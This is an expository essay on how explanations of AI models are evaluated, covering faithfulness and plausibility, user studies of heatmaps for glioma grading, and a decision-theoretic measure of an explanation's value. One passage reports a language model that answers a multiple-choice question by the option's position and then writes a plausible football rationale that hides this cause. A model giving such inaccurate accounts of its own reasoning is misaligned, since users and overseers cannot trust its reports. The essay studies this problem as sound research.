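# Judging explanations of AI systems by their use: verifying decisions, finding biases and understanding models

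## What explanations of AI systems are and how they have been judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a user cannot simply read the reason for a decision from those numbers. An explanation is something smaller that a person can understand, such as a coloured map laid over an image, a similar past case or a paragraph of text. Researchers have built many methods for producing explanations, but judging the explanations is harder, partly because "good" can mean several things.

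Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, gave six neurosurgeons an AI model that uses MRI scans to grade gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, as low-grade or high-grade. The model graded about 88% of test scans correctly. Each grade came with a heatmap in which redder areas counted for more in the prediction, and the researchers asked the surgeons how closely the red areas matched their clinical judgement. One surgeon gave a heatmap 75 out of 100 because it picked out the tumour well on one type of MRI image, but the surgeon wanted more weight on another type.

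That heatmap's score of 75 measures its agreement with the surgeon. It could instead be judged by whether its red areas are the ones the network used, or by whether a surgeon who sees it catches more of the network's wrong grades. The last test is closest to what these surgeons wanted, since five of the six said they would look at a heatmap to verify the AI's decision.

### Forms of explanation

Heatmaps are a kind of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The methods differ in how they arrive at the score. The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, meaning how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model that imitates the complex one in that neighbourhood. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing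 a joint payoff among players. If $N$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

which is the average difference that adding feature $i$ makes, over all the orders in which one could add the features. The number of subsets explodes as features multiply, so in practice SHAP approximates the sum.

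Other explanations use example inputs. A similar-example explanation shows the user past inputs that resemble the new one, often with their correct labels. A counterfactual example shows a changed input that would have received a different output. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) give the example of a film review that a model classifies as negative because it calls the film "boring". Replacing that word with "great" changes the classification to positive. Concept scores estimate how much a prediction depends on a concept that people have a name for, such as an irregular tumour edge, rather than on individual pixels or words.

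Language models can also produce their own explanations. A written rationale is a prose justification given with an answer, and a reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps the model writes before answering. Sparse autoencoders instead break the model's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers then label in words (such as "mentions of legal contracts"). The explanation of an output is a list of the features that were active when the model produced it.

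Most of these methods can explain a single output, and some describe the model as a whole. Research interest has moved from feature attribution toward concept-based work. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that feature attribution was the most common form of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) looked at papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that concept-based work, in which they include sparse autoencoders, made up 31%, and feature attribution 18%. Practice seems to differ from research and may lag behind it, since 71% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used feature attribution in a recent project.

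### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two main terms in the literature on judging explanations are *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. Most later work uses the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output.

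An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the glioma network had learned to read the grade from a tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A heatmap that highlighted only the tag would be faithful but look absurd to any surgeon, while one that highlighted only the tumour would look excellent but be false. Something close to the second case happens with real methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that edge detectors, which trace the outlines in an image without using the model, can pass for explanations of it.

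Rationales from language models have the same problem. In an example that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce, a model must decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B is "plausible", the model answers B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, so that B is "implausible", the model answers B again and explains that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the option's position, which probably drove both answers.

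Plausibility and faithfulness need different measurements. To measure plausibility, a researcher can ask people to rate explanations or compute how much an explanation overlaps with one that a human made. If $H$ is the area that the heatmap highlights and $M$ is the outline that a doctor drew around the tumour, a common score is intersection over union, $|H\cap M|/|H\cup M|$, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). This score does not depend on how the model works. Faithfulness tests have to involve the model, for instance by deleting the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these tests should not involve human judgement, because a person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. A surgeon who sees a strange heatmap lacks that knowledge. As Dembinsky,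 Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that drew the map, and the surgeon cannot tell which by studying the map more closely.

Jin and colleagues measured both properties for 16 heatmap methods. To measure faithfulness, they made synthetic scans and trained a network that, according to their checks, used the tumour's shape on the contrast-enhanced image and nothing on the other images. A faithful heatmap of the contrast-enhanced image should therefore have its weight inside the tumour. None of the 16 methods placed even half of the weight there on average. SmoothGrad, which the surgeons rated highest on average, placed about 3% there. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surgeons had rated heatmaps for a different network, on real patients' scans. The surgeons also barely agreed with one another. Their ratings had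 a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers then asked whether surgeons could at least use a heatmap's plausibility to spot a wrong grade. For 12 of the 16 methods, a computed plausibility score differed significantly between correctly and wrongly graded scans, but the scores overlapped so much that the researchers doubted a surgeon could use the difference. Their doubt seems right, though they inferred it from computed scores. Settling the question would take an experiment that counts the wrong grades surgeons catch with and without the heatmap.

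Two arguments from Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that faithfulness would not be a sufficient standard for explanations even if the methods were better. The first is that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works, but a user would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result.

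*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the second argument, which makes the opposite case. Some text classifiers have two parts: one selects words from the input, and the other makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. But the *pattern* of selection can encode the answer. The first part might select words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative", in which case the user learns nothing from the words themselves. To check whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one model on film reviews, it correctly predicted the model's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. As they acknowledge, this does not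 prove that the model used the pattern, but the usual standard of faithfulness does not rule it out.

### Three levels of evaluation

If neither property guarantees that an explanation helps, the direct way to find out is to give it to someone with a task and see whether it helps them do it. The call for this kind of test goes back largely to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they complained that evaluation in the field relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what those people do.

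*Application-grounded* evaluation is at the top, and it tests explanations with real users on the real task. For a diagnostic aid, this means measuring whether doctors make better diagnoses, for example by spotting more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

*Human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task enough for lay people to take part, while keeping its essence. This makes it cheaper and allows many more participants. Researchers might show people two explanations and ask which is better, or ask them to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (a test of simulatability). This kind of evaluation suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand fastest under time pressure.

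*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It scores explanations on a formal stand-in for quality, such as the size of a decision tree or the overlap of a heatmap with an outline. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, and also for immature methods or where such experiments would be unethical. The first condition matters most, because without that validation the score has no known connection to anyone's performance. For example, a small decision tree is a fair target if earlier experiments have shown that people use small trees well.

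Not everyone accepts that tests with people should rank highest. Nauta and colleagues collect the objections: results from user studies are hard to replicate, a study of an early design can lead researchers to abandon a good idea, and people favour simple explanations that match what they expected, which penalises methods that accurately show a model's odd behaviour. The last objection is serious when a study asks people which explanation they like, but much weaker when it measures whether they catch more errors, because a heatmap that people find ugly would still score well if it exposed a bad prediction.

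### What researchers have measured in practice

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies used domain experts, so roughly one paper in twenty tested its method on the sort of person who might use it. The share of papers with user studies stayed near 20% over the period, even as quantitative evaluation became more common.

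Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven properties. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) takes this figure from the same review and argues against using plausibility as an aim at all.

Tests with people are no more common in newer counts. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences. Only 11% included a user study, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The 11% does not show that user studies have halved from the earlier 22%, because the two reviews drew on different conferences and selected papers differently. The newer review also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, and used a language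 model to answer the questions about each paper. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of cases, but they checked only 25. The 56% may cover several kinds of test, because "faithfulness" does not refer to a single one. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys of such measures, reports that papers use the same name for different measurements and different names for the same one.

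*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower figure. Working with a librarian, the team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of these, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. This share is best taken as a minimum, because the published search terms do not include the word "study". The search could easily have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine in every ten papers that tested with people, the true share would be about 7%.

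Their findings about the 128 papers are arguably more informative than the percentage. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. So a paper can count as "tested with people" without measuring utility, meaning how much better people do at a task with the explanation than without it.

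Medical imaging research shows how easily the terms are confused. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) aims to validate the "clinical utility" of its system's explanations. It computes the overlap between heatmaps and tumour outlines, and asks three radiologists to rate their trust in the predictions and the clarity of the explanations on a five-point scale. Both methods measure how the explanations and predictions seem. A radiologist could give the highest rating for both trust and clarity and still accept as many wrong diagnoses as before.

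Most people who use explanations in their work believe that they help. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said that explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said moderately. Yet only 12% had run a user study, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. When using explanations, 59% wanted to find patterns in their data, 59% wanted to increase trust, and 53% wanted to debug a model. These aims can conflict, since an explanation that increases trust in a faulty model may well make debugging it harder.

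## Choosing the goal an explanation should serve

Before testing an explanation against any of these aims, a researcher has to choose one and define what reaching it would mean. "Increase trust" could describe a doctor who rightly stops worrying about a reliable model, or a doctor who stops checking a bad model. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, makes such aims precise by asking what the explanation is about (the topic), who receives it (the stakeholder), what it is for (the goal), and which method produces it (the instrument). Once someone has fixed the topic, stakeholder and goal, they should adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers that end.

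Nobody can judge an explanation method before specifying its goal in some detail. Buchholz complains that the EU's data protection regulation and the draft of its AI Act both required transparency without specifying what people should learn from it.

An explanation's topic is easy to get wrong because explanations of different things can look alike. Buchholz compares two systems that write explanations in English. One tells the user that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. The other tells a passenger that a self-driving car is moving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. The bird system describes features in the photograph that distinguish the species from others. The car system describes the parts of the scene that the driving network weighted most heavily. A passenger who wanted to know what the network responds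 to would learn little from the bird system's method, although its sentences have the same form.

Stakeholders in the same role can also have different goals. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the bank's model turned them down, and one who is curious about machine learning may also want to know how the model works. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) groups uses by three kinds of people and finds that the uses overlap. Developers debug models and choose between them, end users want to do a task better with the model than without it, and people affected by a decision want to challenge it or get a better outcome next time. Any of them may also want to understand the model.

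Buchholz's rule cannot rank goals. If a company wants hospitals to accept its product, a heatmap that always looks convincing serves that goal very well, even when the product is faulty. According to Davis and colleagues, explanations became tied to trust in roughly this way, because researchers who built early recommender systems believed that their systems worked and wanted a sceptical public to use them. Jacovi and Goldberg object that persuasion is a goal of whoever supplies the explanation. The recipient wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. A test of utility should therefore use the recipient's goal.

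### What people want explanations for

The obvious way to learn what recipients want from an explanation is to ask them. For *EUCA* (End-User-Centered Explainable AI), Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people around Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI. The interviews covered four imagined tasks: pricing a house for sale, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and using a bird-recognition tool to prepare for an exam.

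The participants did not come up with the goals themselves. The researchers took eleven from earlier literature and presented them as storyboards:

- deciding how far to trust the AI
- making sure that it is safe
- detecting bias
- dealing with a prediction that the user did not expect
- dealing with a prediction that the user did expect
- telling similar cases apart
- learning from the AI
- improving the predicted outcome
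- communicating with other people
- writing a report
- balancing several objectives

In one diabetes storyboard, for instance, a healthy person with no family history of the disease receives a high risk score. For each goal, the researchers asked whether the participant would accept the AI's help, whether they wanted an explanation, and what it should contain. They then gave the participant cards with mock-ups of twelve kinds of information, including feature importance, similar examples and decision rules, and asked them to pick, rank and combine the useful ones.

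Participants had two broad motives for wanting explanations. The researchers call the first motive "first and fundamental": to check the AI's prediction, and to trust and understand the system. They group trust, safety, bias and disagreement with the AI under it. The other motive was personal improvement, such as learning to tell birds apart or lowering one's risk of diabetes. Verification came first because improvement depends on it. Few people want advice on lowering a risk they do not believe they have. One participant said that once they trusted the system, they would not dig into the reasons for a diabetes prediction and would want to know how to reduce the risk.

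This ordering is suggestive, but the storyboards may have encouraged it. Several described the participant as doubting the AI, which could make people want to check it. The answers also came from a small convenience sample reacting to mock-ups, so they show what people thought they wanted. The best reason to take the ordering seriously is that five of the six neurosurgeons in the glioma study, who worked with a real model, also wanted to use heatmaps for verification.

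Participants' requests changed a lot with their goal. Some wanted no explanation when a prediction matched their expectations. To judge the car's safety, they asked for its results in extreme cases, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road. To check the diabetes model for bias, they wanted to know whether its training data included people like them. One participant felt unqualified to judge medical reasoning and said that knowing the model's accuracy would be enough. Much of this is evidence about performance or data, so asking about the goal can reveal that the user needs something other than an explanation of a decision.

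An explanation can also suit one goal but mislead when used for another. Participants readily understood feature importance, shown as a bar chart or a coloured map, and selected it 143 times out of a possible 248. They used it to compare the AI's reasons with their own, which suits verification. But when the goal was to lower the risk of diabetes, some took the bars to show causes. One participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise and decided to focus on diet instead of going to the gym every day. The chart shows how much each feature affects the model's prediction, which may differ from how much changing that feature would help the patient.

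### How the goal changes what makes an explanation good

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a survey to test whether the importance of an explanation's properties depends on the goal it serves. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers who owned investments to rate the importance of twelve properties on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated the properties separately for five usage contexts: assessing what an AI can do, getting support for a decision, adjusting how the AI behaves, learning about a subject, and auditing a model. Experts who had experience building models also rated them for improving a model.

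These are the combined average ratings for five of the properties in three of the contexts:

| Property | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model | Assessing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 | 4.10 |
| Communicating the AI's uncertainty | 4.31 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.07 | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Completeness (covering everything the AI uses, or many of its outputs) | 3.34 | 4.28 | 3.45 |
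| Coherence (fitting what the user already knows) | 3.43 | 3.27 | 3.69 |

The importance of completeness varies most with the goal. An auditor who sees only part of what a model uses could miss the part that breaks the law, whereas someone deciding on one case mainly needs to know how far to rely on one output. Some respondents said they would give up a little faithfulness for an explanation that newcomers could understand quickly, but for auditing, faithfulness was clearly the most important property.

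Each expert considered one of five applications, including hiring, medical diagnosis and loans, and the application made no significant difference to their ratings. But with 35 experts spread over five applications, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't establish that results carry over from one field to another when the goal is the same. Liao and colleagues also warn that opinions about importance may not match how people behave when they use an explanation.

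Coherence, which is close to plausibility, ranked tenth of the twelve properties overall. People who rate it low may still find a coherent explanation more persuasive. But if they do not think they need explanations to match what they already know, it is odd that plausibility was the most commonly measured property in the review by Nauta and colleagues.

### The case against aiming for plausibility

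Jin, Li and Hamarneh, who ran the glioma study, go further in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* and recommend against using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. They argue that an explanation is supposed to reveal how the model reached its decision, so it should be judged against the model's decision process, just as a microscope image is judged against the thing under the lens. An expert's label is a sensible standard for a model's tumour grade, because the model is supposed to reproduce what experts know about tumours. But a doctor's outline of the tumour records where a doctor would look, and as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* also points out, the model's real mechanism may be nothing like what people already know.

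A plausibility score depends on both the model and the explanation method. If someone retrains the model to attend to the tumour, the score may rise because the model has improved. Usually, however, researchers keep the model as it is and select among methods for plausibility. This doesn't correct the model's wrong grades, and a method that draws more convincing heatmaps will tend to draw them for those grades too. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a *misleading explanation*.

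In a test of 16 heatmap methods on the brain tumour task, the methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, as predicted. This is partly because an explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the model's probability for the true grade by a set margin. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so only plausibility could vary between them. The result is still informative, because a method could in principle gain its extra plausibility only on correct predictions, and these methods apparently did not.

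Misleading explanations do harm only if people act on them. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded tumours, saw the AI's grade with a heatmap, and then gave a final grade. The surgeons also rated how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 for the 649 decisions in which the surgeon's final grade agreed with the AI, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it did not. After adjusting for how easy each scan was to grade, the researchers conclude that plausible explanations make acceptance more likely. But a surgeon who had already reached the same grade as the AI may have liked the heatmap for that reason. I expect some effect in the direction they claim, but we can't estimate its size from these data.

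### An explanation as a test of the user's hypothesis

In place of plausibility, Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose that an explanation should work like a statistical test. The user has a hypothesis, such as "this grade is right" or "this model is fair", and wants a neutral way to check it. A test that nearly always supports the hypothesis is useless for this.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose that a surgeon looks at a heatmap and finds it convincing. The odds that the grade is right become

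$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The glioma model was right 88% of the time. If a method's heatmaps convinced the surgeon for 90% of right grades and 90% of wrong ones, the last fraction would be 1, and the surgeon should still put the chance of a correct grade at 88%. Suppose a second method convinced the surgeon for 90% of right grades but only 30% of wrong ones. A convincing heatmap would then raise the chance to about 96%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to about 51%, which is a good reason to look at the scan again. The second method has the lower average plausibility, so a researcher who selected for plausibility would pick the first, which doesn't help the surgeon tell right grades from wrong ones.

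Plausibility still matters here. The surgeon judges how sensible the heatmap looks, and this judgement is useful if it varies with what the surgeon wants to know. Jin, Li and Hamarneh turn this idea into a correlation measure for screening explanation methods and into theorems about the accuracy of a person and an AI together. For someone looking for bias, an *implausible* explanation of a correct decision may be more valuable, such as a heatmap that highlights a hospital tag on a correctly graded scan.

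The comparison with statistics is imperfect because a statistician can usually work out how often a test gives a false result, while a surgeon has no such figure for a heatmap unless someone has measured it.

### Defences of plausible explanations

Many researchers still want explanations to be plausible. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility in their requirements because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) agrees that usefulness is the ultimate goal, but argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility affects how people make sense of things.

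User acceptance is a weak reason to want plausible explanations, because a user who is verifying an output wants to avoid accepting a wrong one. Intelligibility is a better reason, since a blotchy heatmap that matches nothing a surgeon recognises may be unreadable. Jin, Li and Hamarneh agree that plausible features help people understand, but deny that they are necessary. In their example, a model identifies a bee in a photograph by the flower it is sitting on. A viewer might be puzzled by a heatmap over the flower, but one who reads in a caption that the model is using the flower understands what it did and can see that this is a bad way to recognise bees. They did not test this example on people, but it shows how an explanation can become intelligible while its content stays implausible. Respondents in the survey by Liao and colleagues seem to have drawn a similar distinction, since they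 rated comprehensibility well above coherence.

A different defence applies to language models, whose written rationales are fluent and easy to follow even when nobody knows whether they are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rationales can still be *actionable*, meaning they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. The paper suggests treating a rationale as an argument for a person to weigh, not as a report on the model's reasoning. For example, a medical system could present the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

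This defence works when the user can check the argument against the world. If a rationale cites a dark region on a scan, the doctor can check whether the region is there, regardless of why the model mentioned it. The defence is much weaker when the user wants to find a bias or understand the model, because the question is then about the model itself. For example, judging the two throw-in rationales as arguments about football would not have led an investigator to suspect the position of the options.

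Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede this. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to read rationales as arguments. The two positions are consistent if the need for faithfulness depends on the goal, though the paper does not draw the distinction in this way. It is an opinion paper without an experiment, so it does not test whether people weigh rationales critically. It does cite studies in which people found rationales persuasive even when the model was wrong.

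### Understanding for its own sake

Judging explanations by their use may seem to treat understanding as a mere tool. A biologist might want to know how a model predicts protein shapes without having any decision to make, and it would be strange to call a good explanation worthless to them.

Davis and colleagues deny that explanations have intrinsic value. They argue that a model's predictions can be checked against correct answers, but there is generally no "correct" explanation to check against. They liken explanations to charts, which researchers judge by the tasks that people perform with them. This is a good argument about how to measure explanations, but it does not show that understanding is worthless unless someone acts on it.

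Buchholz gives a better answer, which is that the goal of an explanation can itself be *epistemic*, meaning that it concerns what someone knows or understands. An explanation is then a means to understanding, which may or may not serve a further goal, such as contesting a decision. On this account, the biologist is no counterexample to judging explanations by their use, because understanding is the use. The biologist still has to specify which aspect of the model they want to understand.

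An explanation meant only to give understanding still needs a test, because feeling that one understands is poor evidence of understanding. A surgeon could look at the output of an edge detector, see a neat outline of the tumour, and form a confident but false idea of the network. Asking the surgeon to predict the network's output on new scans would expose the mistake, even if the knowledge had no practical use.

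The objection still partly applies to relying on prediction alone. Someone could notice that the network classifies every scan from one hospital as high-grade, and predict its output very well, without knowing that it relies on the tag in the corner. Asking what the network would do if the tag were erased is a better test of whether they know the reason. Even so, these questions measure what a person can do with their understanding, and understanding may involve more than that.

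### Three goals and their right answers

Verifying a decision, discovering a bias and understanding a model need different tests because they have different right answers. Suppose the glioma network grades a low-grade tumour as high-grade because of the hospital's tag. A surgeon who wants to verify the decision should reject "high-grade". Someone who wants to understand the network and has to predict its output should answer "high-grade". An auditor looking for bias should answer that the network relies on the tag. A study in which participants only graded the tumour would miss the last two kinds of success.

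The most harmful errors also differ, although the stakes in a particular case can change them. A surgeon who accepts a bad grade may choose the wrong treatment, which is usually worse than losing some time on a second look after rejecting a good one. An auditor who misses a bias may clear the model for use on thousands of patients, which is usually worse than the unnecessary work caused by a false alarm.

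| | Verifying a decision | Discovering a bias | Understanding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asks** | A user with one output to act on, such as a surgeon | A developer, auditor or regulator | A developer, a researcher, or a user learning what the model can do |
| **Question** | Is this output correct? | Does the model rely on something it should not, or have a tendency it should not have? | What will the model do on a new or altered input, and why? |
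| **Action taken** | Accept the output, reject it or check further | Retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it | Decide where to rely on the model, or revise a theory of how it works |
| **What counts as the right answer** | The truth about the case, such as the tumour's real grade | A bias that researchers planted or confirmed by other means, or its confirmed absence | The model's actual output, even when that output is wrong |
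| **Costliest error** | Accepting a wrong output | Clearing a biased model | Being confident in a false account of the model and relying on it where it fails |

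## Stating the goal as a decision and finding how much an explanation could add

Once researchers know what counts as a right answer and which errors are most serious, they can express the goal mathematically as a decision. They can then calculate how much any explanation could help before testing one on people. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) give a framework for this based on decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a specific decision.

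### The parts of a decision

The *state* $s$ is the fact, unknown to the person, that determines how well their choice turns out. The *action* $a$ is what they choose, and the *payoff* $u(a,s)$ is a number that measures how good that action is in that state. The *signal* is the information they have when they choose.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the state is whether it will rain and the action is whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −100 for going without one in the rain, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 for the other two outcomes, so a person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast is useful to them only if it sometimes moves their estimate of that chance across the threshold.

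The researcher also needs to know how often each signal occurs together with each state, which they usually estimate from past cases. They can then calculate two scores for an ideal reasoner, who knows these frequencies exactly, updates by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. If this reasoner sees no signal, they have to take the same action every time, and the best they can do is

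$$R_\varnothing=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[u(a,s)].$$

If they see a signal $V$, they can pick the best action for each value $v$ that it takes, and they score

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)\mid V=v]\Bigr].$$

The difference $R_V-R_\varnothing$ is the value of the information in the signal $V$. Nobody who sees only $V$ can score above $R_V$ on average. People often score below it because they may misinterpret an AI's advice or give it the wrong weight, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes.

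### The three goals as decisions

For a surgeon verifying a glioma grade, the state is whether the AI's grade is right, the actions are to accept or reject it, and the signal is the scan, the grade and the heatmap. The researcher could instead define the state as the tumour's true grade. With only two grades the definitions are equivalent, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, because anyone who sees the AI's grade and knows whether it is wrong also knows the true one. With three or more grades, a surgeon could know that the AI is wrong without knowing the true grade, so the researcher has to choose whether the task is to verify the AI's grade or to identify the true one.

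For bias discovery, the state is the bias the model actually has, and the action is to name a bias. Guo and colleagues set the payoff at 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. For a small audit of a language model's training data, they use a simpler version in which the auditor only decides whether to flag the model. The payoff in that version is accuracy, so a missed bias and a false alarm count as equally bad. An auditor who mainly fears clearing a biased model should use a payoff that penalises misses more.

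When the goal is understanding, the state is the model's output on a given input, and the action is the person's prediction of that output before seeing it. The payoff could be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Or the person could give a probability $q$ that the model will answer "high-grade" and receive $-(q-s)^2$, where $s$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means people maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It helps distinguish someone who knows what the model will do from someone who guessed correctly.

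There is usually more than one way to turn a goal into a decision. Suppose a developer uses pictures to find out which concepts a network has learned. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in an earlier version of *Explanations are a Means to an End*, say that the payoff could reward the developer for identifying the concepts or for improving the model afterwards. They consider improving the model more convincing evidence of real-world value. But that test is harder to interpret, because a developer could understand the concepts perfectly and still have no good way to fix the model.

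### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which compare different pairs of scores. Let $X$ be the input, such as a scan. The *theoretic value* of an explanation is

$$\Delta_{\mathcal E}=R_X-R_\varnothing,$$

which is how much an ideal reasoner gains from seeing the input. No explanation appears in this formula, so every explanation method has the same theoretic value on a given task, including a heatmap coloured in at random. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman describes the ceiling as a property of the task and not of the method. If $\Delta_{\mathcal E}$ is close to zero, then the details of individual cases hardly matter to the decision, and a study of that task could say little about whether an explanation works.

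The *human-complementary value* takes account of what people already know. If $Y^H$ is the person's own judgement without the AI, then

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}}=R_{Y^H\cup X}-R_{Y^H}.$$

The ideal reasoner here starts with the person's judgement and then sees the input. If the input adds a lot to that judgement, the person is missing useful information in it, and an explanation might help them find it.

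The *behavioural value* is what happens when real people use the explanation. If $B$ is their average payoff with it and $B_{\neg\mathcal E}$ is their average payoff without it, then

$$\Delta_{\text{behav}}=B-B_{\neg\mathcal E}.$$

A user study estimates this quantity, which is the utility of the explanation in the ordinary sense. It is negative if the explanation makes people's decisions worse. It can also be larger than the theoretic value, because people without the explanation may do worse than an ideal reasoner who sees nothing.

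The 2025 version of the paper illustrates the difference between the theoretic and human-complementary values with house prices. The payoff is minus the percentage error of an estate agent's estimate, and the input is the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. The theoretic value was 24.2% in mean absolute percentage error, and the human-complementary value was 9%. The human estimates already reflected much of what an ideal reasoner could learn from the three features, so an explanation could help far less than the theoretic value suggests.

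Guo and colleagues also apply the framework to chest X-rays. The state is whether the patient has a heart problem, which the researchers inferred from two blood tests, and the action is whether to carry out an invasive procedure. The payoff is 1 for doing the procedure on a patient with the problem, 0 for doing it on a patient without the problem, and a fixed amount in between for not doing it. They estimate the potential gain at about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, so an explanation could improve decisions on this task.

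The 0.12 is more meaningful than the 25%. Adding 1 to every payoff would raise the baseline from roughly 0.5 to 1.5 and reduce the gain from 25% to about 8% of the baseline, without changing which action is best or how much the information is worth. The "human" judgements came from a rule that the researchers applied to radiologists' written reports, and no doctor made these decisions. Estimates of what an explanation could add to them may therefore not hold for a doctor who is looking at the X-ray and deciding what to do.

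### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The theoretic value leaves out the explanation because of a result that at first seems to undermine the whole field. Let $\hat Y$ be the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation that some method computes from the input and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}.$$

In words, an ideal reasoner who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation.

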